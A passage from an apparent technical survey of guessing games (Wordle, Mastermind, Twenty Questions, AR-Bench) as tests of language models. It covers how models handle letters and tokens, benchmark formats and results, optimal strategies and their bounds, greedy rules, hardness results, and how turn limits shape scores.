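If the reply gives only the number of right places, the game is harder to play and much harder to analyse. For *n* = 3, a check of the cases gives a best average of 2.5 guesses instead of 2. For large *n*, Kutin and colleagues report that the number of guesses needed grows in proportion to *n*, as it does when the reply shows which places are right, but the exact proportion is unknown. Nobody has found the best strategy in general for this kind of reply, although a simple rule is optimal when the reply shows the places.

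### Wordle: letters and word pieces

Wordle's colours are easy to use for a player who can see the letters, but language models read tokens. MOGUL, for example, may reach a model as MOG and UL, according to *WORDLE Arena for LLMs*, a website that sets models the daily puzzle. The model has to have learned that the third letter is a G, because the input doesn't show it. According to the website, early models reused letters they knew to be absent, ignored known positions and guessed strings that weren't words, even though they could discuss Wordle strategy fluently.

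Language models are worse at locating letters than at counting them. *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) tested seven models on strings of 4 to 10 letters. GPT-4o, the best of them, counted the occurrences of a given letter correctly 89% of the time but located its first occurrence only 65% of the time. Across all seven models, the averages were 77% for counting and 44% for locating. Models were also worse at locating a letter when it sat inside a longer token. In Wordle, using a grey square mostly requires knowing whether a letter is present, while using a green or yellow square requires knowing where it is, and these models were less reliable at that.

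Reasoning models avoid this problem by spelling words out before they answer. In *SubTokenTest*, Hou, Hu and Zhang (2026) gave models a record of keystrokes, including backspaces, and asked for the final text. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4, which don't reason first, got none right, while DeepSeek-R1 got 94% and GPT-5 got 100%. On the keystroke tasks, R1 used about 2,100 tokens per answer, a hundred times as many as V3. When the researchers reduced o4-mini's reasoning effort, its accuracy at repairing text with substituted characters fell from 47% to 20%. A Wordle score may therefore depend a good deal on how much reasoning the tester allows.

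Access to the letters isn't enough. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) added spelling information to the lists of numbers a model uses to represent tokens. Accuracy on questions such as "what is the third letter of banana?" rose by 5.9%. But when asked to spell a word backwards, the models consistently wrote it forwards.

Testers can also reduce the model's work through the prompt. *PilotRL* (2025) puts spaces between the letters of a guess, as LMRL Gym does, and writes the reply the same way, for example "b y g g b", where b stands for an absent letter. Tajwar and colleagues use a sentence for each letter, stating whether it is in the right position, elsewhere in the word or absent. Both formats carry the same information as coloured squares. *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025) instead has the model choose one letter at a time, with a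 reply after each. The model can then use each reply to choose the next letter, which makes the game easier, so the scores aren't comparable with those for ordinary Wordle.

*WORDLE Arena for LLMs* reports that newer reasoning models have largely closed the gap. Snorkel AI's leaderboard supports this, since even o3-mini won 90% of its games, all of which used uncommon words. Evidence on how often recent models still contradict an earlier reply is less direct.

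Letting a model reconsider its guesses can reveal avoidable mistakes. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) asked five models to review each Wordle guess before submitting it. Their score runs from 1 for a win on the first guess down to 0 for a loss, so a win on the fourth guess earns 0.5. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite went from 0.088 to 0.275 and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 0.307 to 0.365. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the five, barely changed (0.423 to 0.437), and Mistral Large stayed close to zero. Flash Lite's large gain suggests that many of its initial choices had faults it could see on review. Those faults may have been poor strategy rather than contradictions of earlier colours. Stav and colleagues see the review in word games as a second opinion on strategy, but only a count of the guesses that contradicted earlier colours could show which kind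 of fault it corrected.

One test in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) forbids the model to use a certain letter, as a grey square does in Wordle. GPT-5.5 broke the rule 8 times while attempting the task, Claude 4.7 Opus 72 times and DeepSeek V4 Pro 566 times. These counts exclude responses that used the letter while explaining that the task couldn't be done, which made up 443 of GPT-5.2's 493 failures. A longer text also offers many more chances to slip than a five-letter guess.

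Sudoku tests whether models can satisfy constraints without requiring them to spell. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Pro solved none of 200 extremely hard puzzles in April 2026. In October, on 50 such puzzles, GPT-6.1 Sol gave 12 answers that broke a row, column or box rule, GPT-6 Astra gave 4 and Claude Opus 5.5 gave 3. A Sudoku grid has far more constraints than six Wordle replies, so models this strong probably don't break many in Wordle.

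### Twenty Questions: the guesser writes the question

The rules of Mastermind and Wordle determine what a reply can mean, while in Twenty Questions the guesser decides this each time it writes a question. To get a full bit of information from a yes or no, it has to find a property that about half of the remaining possibilities share. Choosing the question is the hard part, because the reply is usually easy to interpret.

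In Twenty Questions, both players must also mean the same thing by a reply. "Is it made of metal?" has no clear yes-or-no answer for a hammer with a wooden handle. If the answerer says yes, a guesser who takes this to mean entirely metal will rule out hammers. A "maybe" avoids that false impression, but it leaves the guesser unsure whether the object is partly metal or the question was badly put. Mastermind's counts also leave several codes possible, but the guesser can list them exactly. All this assumes that the answerer knows the facts and doesn't make mistakes.

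Each reply can give more information when it isn't limited to yes or no. Hutson, Vennemeyer and colleagues (2025), in *GuessingGame*, measured how much this helps. The hidden answer was one of 858 everyday objects, and the guesser could ask up to 50 questions but wasn't given a list of the objects. One copy of Llama-3.3 70B guessed, a second answered, and a third rejected questions that broke the rules, such as "What is the object?"

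The guesser found 32.1% of the objects when it could ask only yes-or-no questions, and slightly more, 39.4%, when it could ask anything. Even then, only 5.9% of its questions were open-ended. Hutson and colleagues then required every question except a final guess to be open-ended.

| Guesser | Free choice: success | Questions | Open questions required: success | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 39.4% | 23.3 | 97.4% | 8.3 |
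| GPT-4o | 64.1% | 20.1 | 98.5% | 6.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 74.1% | 16.5 | 87.3% | 13.4 |

The question counts are averages over the games the model won. Finding one of 858 equally likely objects takes 9.7 bits, so even a perfect player who had the list and asked only yes-or-no questions would need at least 9.7 questions on average. Llama and GPT-4o needed fewer, so their replies must have carried more than one bit each.

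Part of the improvement comes from asking less repetitive questions. Without restrictions, Llama tended to ask strings of nearly identical questions, such as whether the object was made in Ohio, then New York, then Germany. Just forbidding two questions of the same type in a row raised its success rate to 80.0%. Requiring open questions also prevents most of these strings, so the richer replies don't explain the whole rise to 97.4%. Open questions also make the score depend on how much the answerer reveals. Asked "What is it used for?", a helpful model may give a description that all but names the object.

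Humans did about as well as the models that had to ask open questions. Two of the researchers found the object in 96.3% of their games, averaging 7.0 questions, and two volunteers found it in 88.8%, averaging 9.2. The comparison is rough because it includes only four players and 160 games.

Since the guesser had no list, Hutson and colleagues couldn't calculate information gain by counting the remaining objects. Instead, another model read each question and reply and scored the concepts they supported, such as "metal" or "kitchen appliance". The researchers turned the scores into a probability distribution *b* over concepts and measured how far each reply shifted it:

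gain = Σ *b*_new log(*b*_new / *b*_old).

Games with a higher average gain tended to be shorter. The rank correlation was −0.63 for Llama under free choice, and −0.95 and −0.90 for the two pairs of people.

The formula makes these correlations less impressive than they look. It assigns a probability of 10⁻¹² to any concept not yet mentioned, so the first mention produces an enormous gain. The measure therefore mostly reflects whether a reply introduces something new. Long games tend to have many late turns that add little new, which would lower their average gain however good the questions were.

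### What a written summary loses

The form of the replies also affects how well a player can summarise them. Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues studied this in *ABBEL* (2025), using five tasks from Tajwar and colleagues: Wordle, Mastermind, Twenty Questions, Guess My City, and a customer-service game about finding the fault in a product. In the ordinary set-up, the model sees every earlier guess and reply. In their set-up, it writes a summary of what it believes after each turn and then sees only that summary. In a third, it sees both the summary and the full history.

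DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro played 40 games of each kind. When the models had only the summary, without the history, success rates fell in many of the games, by up to 50% for V3, 58% for R1 and 17% for Gemini. Models generally did better with both the summary and the history than with the summary alone, so writing a summary did not itself cause the drop.

Errors in the summaries were most common in Wordle and Mastermind. Some were faulty deductions, such as the assumption that a Mastermind code couldn't repeat a digit. In others, the model recorded turns that never happened. A later reply could expose the error, but by then the model had wasted guesses, which is an especially serious problem in Wordle because the model gets only six. A model with the full history can redo its deductions from the start.

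A very short summary can hold everything a Wordle player needs. In one game the answer was GUARD, and after the guess STARE the summary listed C, O, N, Y, S, T and E as excluded and placed A third and R fourth. Mastermind's counts are harder to condense. After the reply to 1-3-4 in the 120-code game, the guesser can write out six cases or keep the guess and its two marks, which is shorter. A summary that reduces the counts to simple facts about each digit will either leave something out or claim too much.

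In Twenty Questions, replies are easy to copy but may be wrong or misleading. When the hidden answer was a waistcoat, Gemini's summary after 15 questions described a garment with short sleeves and a collar, worn with a tuxedo. Gemini had copied the replies accurately and was now considering embroidery. In a separate game with the same answer, DeepSeek R1 had settled on a strapless bridal top. Because Gemini kept every reply, its summaries in Twenty Questions were also longer than the full history. Across all five games, the summaries at turn 20 averaged 21% of the length of the history for V3, 27% for R1 and 52% for Gemini.

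Lidayan and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to write better summaries. They used Combination Lock, a three-character game with Wordle's replies. Because these replies refer to particular places, a program could work out which characters were still possible in each place and reward the model when its summary matched exactly. They trained on digits and tested on letters, with up to 16 attempts. After training, models that saw the full history averaged 9.7 wrong attempts. Models that saw only their summaries averaged 10.8 when trained only on the outcome of the game and 9.0 when also rewarded for correct summaries. With three training runs for each, the difference between 9.7 and 9.0 is small, and it disappeared in a 14B model, where both averaged 8.3. But at both sizes, rewarding correct summaries removed the disadvantage of playing without the history.

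## The best possible play

Researchers have computed the best possible play for Mastermind and Wordle, so a tester can measure how far a model falls short of it. The theory of Twenty Questions is just as exact, but it applies only when the guesser has a list of the possible answers and may ask about any group of them.

### Strategies as trees

A strategy fixes the next guess after every possible series of replies. It is a tree, with the first guess at the root, a branch for each reply, and another guess at the end of each branch. *On Optimal Strategies for Wordle and General Guessing Games* (Cunanan and Thielscher, 2023) uses such trees for any game that the guesser wins by naming the secret.

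Each point in the tree holds a single guess, which can be the winning guess for only one answer. Suppose that *r* different replies leave the game unfinished. The tree then has one first guess, at most *r* second guesses, at most *r*² third guesses, and so on. With *T* guesses, a strategy can therefore win for at most

1 + *r* + *r*² + … + *r*^(*T*−1)

answers.

Mastermind has 14 replies, and four black pegs end the game, so *r* = 13. Three guesses cover at most 1 + 13 + 169 = 183 of the 1,296 codes, and four guesses cover up to 2,380. A guaranteed win therefore takes at least four guesses by this count, but the actual minimum is five. Four are not enough because, after any first guess, some reply leaves at least 256 codes, and the next three guesses can cover at most 183 of those.

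In Wordle, 237 of the 238 colour patterns leave the game unfinished. Two guesses can cover at most 238 words and three at most 56,407, so guaranteeing a win on the original list of 2,315 answers takes at least three guesses. The true minimum is again five. The bound is loose because no real word produces close to 237 different patterns. RAISE produces 123, according to *Effective Wordle Heuristics* (Greenberg, 2024), and gets five greys for 168 of the answers.

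The same count limits the average number of guesses. In the best imaginable Mastermind tree, one code takes one guess, 13 take two, 169 take three and the other 1,113 take four, for an average of 3.85. The equivalent average for Wordle is 2.90. The best real strategies average 4.34 guesses in Mastermind and 3.42 in Wordle.

Twenty Questions has to be counted differently, because the guesser wins only by naming the thing and hearing "yes". Twenty yes-or-no replies can tell apart 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 things, and *Twenty Questions Games Always End With Yes* (2010) traces the game's name to this number. If the final guess takes one of the twenty turns, only 19 replies can come before it, and the limit falls to 2¹⁹ = 524,288.

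### Knuth's five guesses

Knuth (1976), in *The Computer as Master Mind*, proved that five guesses are always enough. His method repeats four steps:

1. List the codes that fit every reply so far.
2. Take each of the 1,296 codes as a possible next guess, including those already ruled out. Sort the listed codes by the reply they would give to it, and note the size of the largest group.
3. Choose the guess whose largest group is smallest. If several tie, prefer one that could be the secret, and then the lowest in numerical order.
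4. Make the guess and keep only the group that matches the reply.

In Knuth's sample game, digits stand for colours and the secret is 3632.

| Guess | Reply | Codes left |
|---|---|---|
| 1122 | 1 black | 256 |
| 1344 | 1 white | 44 |
| 3526 | 1 black, 2 white | 7 |
| 1462 | 1 black, 1 white | 1 |

After three guesses, the possible codes are 3632, 3662, 4562, 4625, 5532, 6425 and 6623. The fourth guess, 1462, can't win because it isn't one of them, but each of the seven codes would produce a different reply, so the fifth guess is sure to be right.

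None of the seven would work as well as 1462 for the fourth guess. If the guesser tried 4625, for example, it would get one black and one white whether the code was 3632 or 3662, and might need a sixth guess. Both 4625 and 1462 average five guesses in total, so the choice between them depends on how many turns remain.

### The best averages

Knuth's method protects against the worst case. It averages about 4.48 guesses, and other researchers gradually found methods with lower averages. Koyama and Lai (1993), in *An Optimal Mastermind Strategy*, found the lowest possible average with an exhaustive search. Renaming the colours or rearranging the places doesn't change the game, so they had to consider only five opening guesses: 1111, 1112, 1122, 1123 and 1234.

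The best Mastermind strategy opens with 1123 and takes 5,625 guesses to solve all 1,296 codes, an average of 4.340 per code. It occasionally needs a sixth guess. Changing one branch limits every game to five guesses and adds one guess to the total.

Bertsimas and Paskov did the same for Wordle in *An Exact Solution to Wordle*. Let *C* be the consistent set and *V*(*C*) the lowest possible average number of guesses from there. A guess *g* sorts *C* into groups *C*_r, one for each reply *r*, and

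*V*(*C*) = min over *g* of [1 + Σ (|*C*_r| / |*C*|) × *V*(*C*_r)],

where |*C*| is the number of words in *C* and the sum leaves out the all-green reply. If one word is left, *V* is 1. If two are left it is 1.5, because the guesser names one and has an even chance of being right. A program can work out larger sets from smaller ones, and it can drop a guess as soon as even the most hopeful estimate for it is worse than the best found so far. The calculation still took days on 64 processor cores.

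The best opening word in Wordle is SALET. Optimal play from there takes 3.421 guesses on average, wins 57.1% of games within three guesses and always wins within five. Bertsimas and Paskov also showed that no strategy can guarantee a win within four.

The choice among good opening words hardly matters. TRACE, followed by perfect play, averages 3.424 guesses. But finding the best strategy requires great precision. When Bertsimas and Paskov added errors of 0.1% to the values of positions partway through the game, their program no longer found the best strategy. With errors of around 10%, some of the resulting strategies could lose.

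Cunanan and Thielscher confirmed the result by a different method. They first found a strategy that uses a total of 7,920 guesses over the 2,315 words, the same average. Then, for each of the 12,972 possible openings, they calculated a total that no strategy starting with it could beat, using the kind of tree count described above. A first rough calculation ruled out only 519 openings. More careful versions left 1,711 candidates, then 324, then 138, and finally only SALET.

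In both games, the best play sometimes includes guesses that can't be right. Suppose a Wordle player opens with LIGHT and gets four greens and a grey L. The answer could be FIGHT, EIGHT, RIGHT, MIGHT, SIGHT, NIGHT or TIGHT, and trying them one by one may use up all the turns. Bertsimas and Paskov's program plays FERMS instead. A green F means FIGHT, a yellow E means EIGHT, and so on for R, M and S.

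Wordle's optional hard mode forbids such guesses by requiring the player to reuse every green and yellow letter, which raises the best average to 3.508 guesses. In Mastermind, a player who may only guess codes that could still be right can average 4.367 guesses at best, according to *Optimal strategy*, a page on a Mastermind website.

The restriction may even help people. Kutin and colleagues cite an analysis of 730 million Wordle games in which players who chose to follow it did better on average than those who didn't. Perhaps careful players are more likely to follow it, or perhaps most people who make an impossible guess do it by mistake.

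### Any yes-or-no question

If the guesser knows how likely each answer is and may ask about any group of answers, Huffman coding, a method from data compression, gives the fewest yes-or-no questions on average. It builds a tree of questions by joining the two least likely answers into a pair, treating the pair as a single answer with their combined probability, and repeating until everything is joined. The guesser then starts at the top of the tree and asks at each fork whether the answer is on the left.

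If the dog is the answer half the time and each of the other seven animals one time in fourteen, Huffman's tree finds the dog in one question, one other animal in three and the remaining six in four. That averages 2.43 questions, and the entropy is 2.40 bits. No method can average fewer questions than the entropy, and *Twenty (simple) questions* (2016) notes that Huffman's method always averages less than one question above it.

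Identifying an animal isn't the same as naming it, though. *Twenty Questions Games Always End With Yes* points out that the best strategy may change if the guesser must finish by naming the answer. For example, suppose there are four animals with probabilities of 30%, 30%, 20% and 20%. Huffman's tree pairs the two likelier animals and the two less likely ones, so two questions always identify the animal. If the second question names one animal of the pair and the reply is no, the guesser needs a third turn to name the other. The average is 2.5 turns. Simply naming the animals one after another, likeliest first, takes

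0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.2 × 4 = 2.3 turns.

Huffman's questions may also be unnatural, such as "Is it a whale, a frog or an eagle?" With *n* answers, there are 2^*n* groups that a question could pick out. *Twenty (simple) questions* shows that a well-chosen set of about 1.25^*n* questions is enough to play optimally whatever the probabilities are, and that for infinitely many values of *n* no much smaller set is enough. *Optimal sets of questions for Twenty Questions* (Filmus and Mehalel, 2021) later gave the approximate size of the smallest such set for every *n*. For the 158 objects in LMRL Gym, 1.25^*n* is about 2 × 10¹⁵.

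A guesser can play almost perfectly with only two kinds of question: "Is it this one?" and "Does it come before this one on the list?" It can always keep its average number of questions to at most one more than the entropy. The second kind of question is the alphabetical trick that some testers ban.

### The greedy rule

Searching the whole tree is slow, so most programs look only one turn ahead. The greedy rule is to choose the question with the highest expected information gain for that turn. Several methods for improving language models' questions also use this rule.

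When the answers are equally likely and the questions are yes-or-no, the greedy choice is the question that splits the remaining answers most evenly. If every split is available, always choosing this way is also the best way to identify the answer. In other games, the greedy choice can be a mistake.

One reason is that the most informative question isn't always the one that wins soonest. In the game with four animals, a question that puts a 30% animal and a 20% animal on each side gives one bit of information, while naming one of the likelier animals gives only 0.88 bits on average. But starting with the even split takes 2.4 turns on average, and starting by naming an animal takes 2.3, because naming an animal can end the game.

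Wordle players face a similar problem. Suppose twelve words are left and the guesser is choosing between two guesses that can't themselves be right. The first sorts the words into four groups of three and gives 2 bits of information. The second sorts them into one group of eight and four single words, and gives 1.6 bits. The next guess can be right for only one word in each group, so the guesser can win on the next turn for four of the twelve words after the first guess, and for five after the second. If the guesser can always find any remaining word one turn later, the second guess is better even though it gives less information.

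Greenberg's results fit this explanation. When guesses were limited to possible answers, the greedy rule averaged 3.496 guesses in Wordle. A rule that chose the word with the largest number of distinct possible replies averaged 3.460.

The greedy rule does come with a guarantee. Suppose there are *n* equally likely answers, the game permits only certain questions, and the best strategy needs *C* questions on average. *A Tight Analysis of Greedy Yields Subexponential Time Approximation* (2019) proves that the greedy average exceeds the best by at most a factor of

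constant × log *n* / log *C*.

For 1,000 answers and a best average of 10 questions, the ratio of logarithms is 3. If the permitted questions are so poor that the best average is about the square root of *n*, the ratio is 2. The paper also constructs games in which the greedy rule does this badly, up to a constant factor, so nobody can prove a much better guarantee for the rule that holds in all games.

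The actual loss in Wordle is far smaller. With all 12,972 words allowed, a greedy program listed by Greenberg averages 3.476 guesses, 1.6% above the best possible average.

### What the hardness results mean

Lokshtanov and Subercaseaux, in *Wordle is NP-hard* (2022), considered a general form of the game with any word list and any number of guesses. They proved that deciding whether the guesser can guarantee a win is NP-hard, so a fast method for every list would also give fast methods for many other problems for which nobody has found one. The problem remains hard if all words have five letters, and approximating the number of guesses needed is also hard beyond a certain accuracy. The five-letter result requires an alphabet that can grow, since 26 letters can form only 11.9 million five-letter strings.

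*A Tight Analysis of Greedy Yields Subexponential Time Approximation* shows that with yes-or-no questions, when the possible answers are not equally likely, it is NP-hard even to get within a factor proportional to log *n* of the best average number of questions.

These theorems describe how the work grows as the games get larger. They don't make ordinary Wordle hard, since it is a single game and computers have solved it. *Finding a Winning Strategy for Wordle is NP-complete* (2022) shows that the difficulty depends on the number of guesses allowed. With a list of *N* words and a limit of *g* guesses, a program can find a winning strategy in a time that grows as *N* to a power proportional to *g*. If the limit stays at six, that power is fixed, although it may be too high to be practical.

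Simple programs take only seconds to come within a few percent of the best average in ordinary Wordle, so the theorems are no excuse for a model that plays it badly. They matter more to a tester who invents a new game, because there may be no quick way to calculate its best score. In that case, a good one-turn rule is a practical substitute.

### From a score to a distance

Several simple programs are reference points for Wordle. Their averages below are for the original 2,315 answers, with all 12,972 words allowed as guesses, and each program keeps playing until it finds the answer.

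| How the program chooses | Average guesses |
|---|---|
| Best possible strategy | 3.421 |
| Most different replies, with tie-breaks | 3.432 |
| Greedy rule | 3.476 |
| Smallest largest group (Knuth's rule) | 3.676 |
| First consistent word in alphabetical order | 4.349 |

The last program doesn't plan at all and merely avoids contradicting the replies. A tester can use it as the zero point of a scale on which perfect play scores 1:

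(simple program's average − model's average) / (simple program's average − best average).

For example, a model that averages 3.9 guesses scores (4.349 − 3.9) / (4.349 − 3.421) ≈ 0.48, about halfway between merely consistent play and perfect play. A negative score means the model does worse than the alphabetical program. If the model loses any games, the tester has to decide how many guesses each loss counts as.

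Detecting small differences between near-perfect players takes many games. Even under perfect play, the number of guesses varies from word to word, so an average over 100 random words has a standard error of about 0.06, slightly more than the gap between the greedy rule and the best strategy. Bertsimas and Paskov used their strategy on the official puzzle for 151 days and averaged 3.45 guesses instead of the expected 3.42, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Running the reference program on the same words as the model removes much of this noise.

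The baseline also has to match the word list. The New York Times, which has owned Wordle since 2022, had moved to a list of 3,158 possible answers by July 2023, and the best average for that list is 3.553 guesses. According to Greenberg's companion website, one answer in July 2025, LORIS, wasn't on the published list, and since February 2026 the newspaper may reuse old answers. Nobody outside the newspaper has the current list, so nobody else can calculate an exact baseline for today's puzzle. Models also fall short of the best play partly because they don't know the list.

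A win rate shows less about the quality of play when players get more guesses than they need. Golde and colleagues allowed 12 guesses at four-peg Mastermind, but Knuth's method never needs more than five, so a model could waste seven guesses in every game and still have a perfect score. o3-mini's 86% win rate is clearly poor by this standard, because the model lost one game in seven despite having more than twice as many guesses as necessary.

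For Twenty Questions in natural language, a tester can calculate at most a lower limit on the best average number of turns. If LMRL Gym's 158 objects are equally likely and every split is possible, that limit is 7.8 turns, including the one that names the object. Real questions may not split the list as evenly, so the true best average could be higher. To find it, a tester would need every question a guesser could ask and the answerer's reply to each one for all 158 objects. Without a fixed list and known probabilities, the tester can't calculate the lower limit either, and can only compare the model with people or other models that played against the same answerer.

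## The horizon: how many turns are allowed and how many are needed

Whether a guesser wins depends on how many turns it is allowed as well as how well it plays. We can compare the turn limits of different games by their slack, which is the number of turns allowed minus the smallest number in which the best strategy is sure to win.

| Game | Turns allowed | Turns needed | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
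| Mastermind, 3 different digits out of 6 | 3 | 4 or 5 | −1 or −2 |
| Wordle, original answer list | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Mastermind, 1,296 codes, in the tests by Golde and colleagues | 12 | 5 | 7 |
| Bulls and Cows, 4 different digits out of 10 | 25 | 7 | 18 |
| The 40 largest cities, with the list shown | 30 | 7 | 23 |

The figure for the cities assumes that the guesser can always split the list evenly. Six yes-or-no replies are then enough to identify the city, and the guesser names it on the seventh turn.

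When a game allows many more turns than players need, most win nearly every time, and only the number of turns they take separates them. Five of the six guessers that Pedrozo and colleagues tested won every game when they could see the list of cities, but their averages ranged from 7.1 to 9.6 turns. A low win rate in such a game is a sign of more basic errors than poorly chosen questions. In Bulls and Cows, a program that guesses any number consistent with the replies so far wins well within 25 turns, so a model that still loses must have contradicted earlier replies or repeated guesses.

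When the limit is very tight, the result depends on luck. Suppose a Wordle player had only two guesses and opened with ARISE, which sorts the 2,315 answers into 123 groups by the colours they produce. The player can win for only one word in each group, or about 5% of the answers, and every word in a group is an equally good second guess. After that opening, a perfect player would therefore have the same expected win rate as the program that takes the first consistent word in alphabetical order. Each would expect about five wins in 100 games, and two or eight would not be unusual.

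### Eight words and three turns

The number of turns left also changes which move is right. Suppose a Wordle player has four greens in _IGHT, and the answer is equally likely to be EIGHT, FIGHT, LIGHT, MIGHT, NIGHT, RIGHT, SIGHT or TIGHT. A wrong guess from this list rules out only itself, because the other seven words would all have produced the same colours. A player who only guesses from the list therefore wins 12.5% of games with one turn left, 25% with two and 37.5% with three.

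The player can instead play FILMS, which can't be the answer. A green F means FIGHT, and a yellow L, M or S means LIGHT, MIGHT or SIGHT. If F, L, M and S are all grey, then EIGHT, NIGHT, RIGHT and TIGHT are left. With one more turn, the player names the word if FILMS has identified it and otherwise picks one of the four. This strategy wins for five of the eight words.

With two more turns, the player can guess INERT after four greys. A yellow E, N or R identifies EIGHT, NIGHT or RIGHT, and if none of them is yellow, the word is TIGHT. The player then always wins on the third turn.

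| Turns left | Name candidates | Play FILMS first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 37.5% | 100% |

The greedy rule ignores how many turns are left. FILMS gives 2 bits of information and naming a candidate gives 0.54 on average, so the rule picks FILMS even on the last turn, when FILMS can't win. In Wordle's hard mode, FILMS is illegal because it drops the green G, H and T, and a player with three turns left has at most a 37.5% chance of winning.

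So a fair prompt has to state the limit. A tester also can't let a model play for 50 turns and report its wins in the first 20 as its score for a 20-turn game, because a model told it had only 20 turns might have started naming candidates earlier.

Testing separately at each limit avoids the problem and can show whether the usual limit allowed enough turns. Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, trained small models on Twenty Questions with 20 turns and then tested them with up to 50. Their best model found 34% of 433 hidden words within 20 turns, and its success rate kept rising with more turns, so 20 were clearly too few for it.

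### AR-Bench: 25 rounds

*From Passive to Active Reasoning* introduced AR-Bench, a set of 6,040 puzzles in which a model has to ask for the information it lacks. Zhou and colleagues give the guesser 25 rounds in each of three tasks:

- In the detective cases, the guesser questions five suspects in a murder, one question at a time, and then accuses one of them. A language model plays the suspects from private stories, and some of them have instructions to mislead. Picking a suspect at random would be right 20% of the time.
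- In the situation puzzles, the guesser has to explain a strange event by asking yes-or-no questions. In one, a family receives a letter from a man who was buried months ago. He had faked his death to escape rival criminals and the police.
- The number game is Bulls and Cows.

The test set has 100 puzzles of each type. The figures for the detective cases and the number game are percentages of puzzles solved, while those for the situation puzzles measure how closely the model's explanation matches the correct one. The student results come from a small trial with undergraduates.

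| Guesser | Detective cases | Situation puzzles | Four-digit numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31 | 43 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 43 | 55 | 12 |
| QwQ-32B | 57 | 49 | 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62 | 41 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 54 | 63 | 35 |
| Students | 80 | 67 | 100 |

The gap between people and models is clearest in the number game. The students found every number, while GPT-4o lost 65 of 100 games with 18 guesses to spare. QwQ-32B, the only reasoning model tested, found only one number. Later reasoning models did so much better on similar games that a fault in the set-up, such as a limit on QwQ-32B's output, may explain its result.

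The narrow gap on the situation puzzles means less than it seems to, because Zhou and colleagues compared each explanation with the correct one character by character. *BALAR* (2026), which tests a different questioning method on the same puzzles, points out that a random rearrangement of the right characters would get a perfect score. Its own evaluation is based on whether the two explanations mean the same thing.

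Zhou and colleagues also tracked progress during the games. In the detective cases and situation puzzles, they counted how many key questions about the story had been answered so far. In the number game, they scored each guess, with full credit for a digit in the right place and half for one in the wrong place. They found that models gained an average of 7.7 points between rounds 5 and 10, but only 2.5 between rounds 20 and 25. GPT-4o's guesses in the number game scored 41% after five rounds, 56% after ten and 70% after 25.

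Some slowing is normal because the easy discoveries come first. But by the end, GPT-4o's conversations had yielded answers to only 51% of the key questions in the detective cases and 44% in the situation puzzles, so much was left to find. Good play would have finished the number game by round seven.

The score for the number game is also an odd measure of progress, because it rewards guesses that are close to the answer rather than informative ones. In Knuth's sample game, the third guess would score 50% by this formula and the fourth 37.5%, even though the fourth left only one possible code.

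Raising the limit from 25 rounds to 100 didn't help Llama-3.1-70B much. Its score in the number game rose from 8% to 18%, and its score on the situation puzzles stayed practically the same, at 54. It solved 37% of the detective cases, compared with 40% or 55% with 25 rounds, depending on which of the paper's tables is right. Seventy-five extra guesses should have made the number game trivial, so a shortage of turns can't have been the main problem.

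GPT-4o misunderstood the counts in 61% of the number games it failed. In 55%, it had found a correct digit but not its position. Models also tended to repeat guesses with small changes, keeping digits they could have ruled out.

### Newer models on the same tasks

In *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents* (2025), Zou, Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models on a number game adapted from AR-Bench. OpenAI's o3-mini found 95% of the numbers and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro found 91%.

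Part of the jump from GPT-4o's 35% probably comes from the adaptation. The small model Qwen-2.5-7B scored 4% in the original and 21% in the adaptation before any training. Even so, both reasoning models are from 2025 and already came close to a perfect score, so the game is unlikely to separate the strongest models of late 2026.

The same two models did much worse on situation puzzles, with character scores of 39 and 49. Zou and colleagues conclude that strong models do well when the possible answers form a list and struggle when they don't. The situation puzzles are weak evidence for this because of how they are scored. A small model trained on the puzzles reached 85, perhaps partly by learning how the reference explanations are worded.

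Better support comes from a task in which the model estimates how much a person values different qualities in films. On this task, o3-mini succeeded 45% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 17%. The answer is a set of continuous numbers, so the model can't work through a list of possibilities.

### What grows with the number of turns

Longer games give the guesser more clues to combine. A guesser that checks each new guess against every earlier reply makes 15 comparisons in a six-turn game and 300 in a 25-turn game. But when a game allows many more turns than are needed, a good player wins well before the limit. The late turns therefore come only from games that have gone badly, and a model's poor play on turn 20 may have less to do with the length of the game than with whatever kept it from winning by turn seven.

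The text also gets longer. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this may be why progress slows, since models often use long texts less well. This explanation is doubtful for the number game, because 25 guesses and their counts fit on one page.

The reasoning that a model writes between guesses takes up far more room than the guesses themselves. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* gave models 32,768 tokens in its experiments with repeated games. It limited each task to three short games so that everything would fit, and any attempt that exceeded the token limit during training earned no reward.

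Errors can persist as well. Zou and colleagues describe this with a measure of how far the guesser is from the truth,

Ψ = −log *b*,

where *b* is the probability that the guesser gives to the true answer. With logarithms to base 2, Ψ is 3 when the guesser gives the truth one chance in eight and 0 when it is certain. A perfect reasoner would update *b* correctly after each reply, but a language model makes mistakes. Zou and colleagues assume that, beyond a certain point, these mistakes grow at least in proportion to Ψ. They prove that a guesser who drifts far enough from the truth will then, on average, stop making progress. They call this region a belief trap.

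Much depends on that assumption, which the researchers checked on the film task with two models. The errors did grow with Ψ. But a player can sometimes escape this kind of trap. In the guitar game, GPT-4 recovered with a single question about music, and a Mastermind player can always recheck the old replies.

Long games also make training harder when the only reward comes at the end. In a lost game, a good early question is penalized as much as the fifteen useless ones that follow it. In the number game, Zou and colleagues ended each training game as soon as a guess contradicted an earlier reply. This raised the success rate from 61% to 91% with one common training method, and from 96% to nearly 100% with a second method. The turns after the first contradiction had apparently been making training less effective.

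### Several games with a memory

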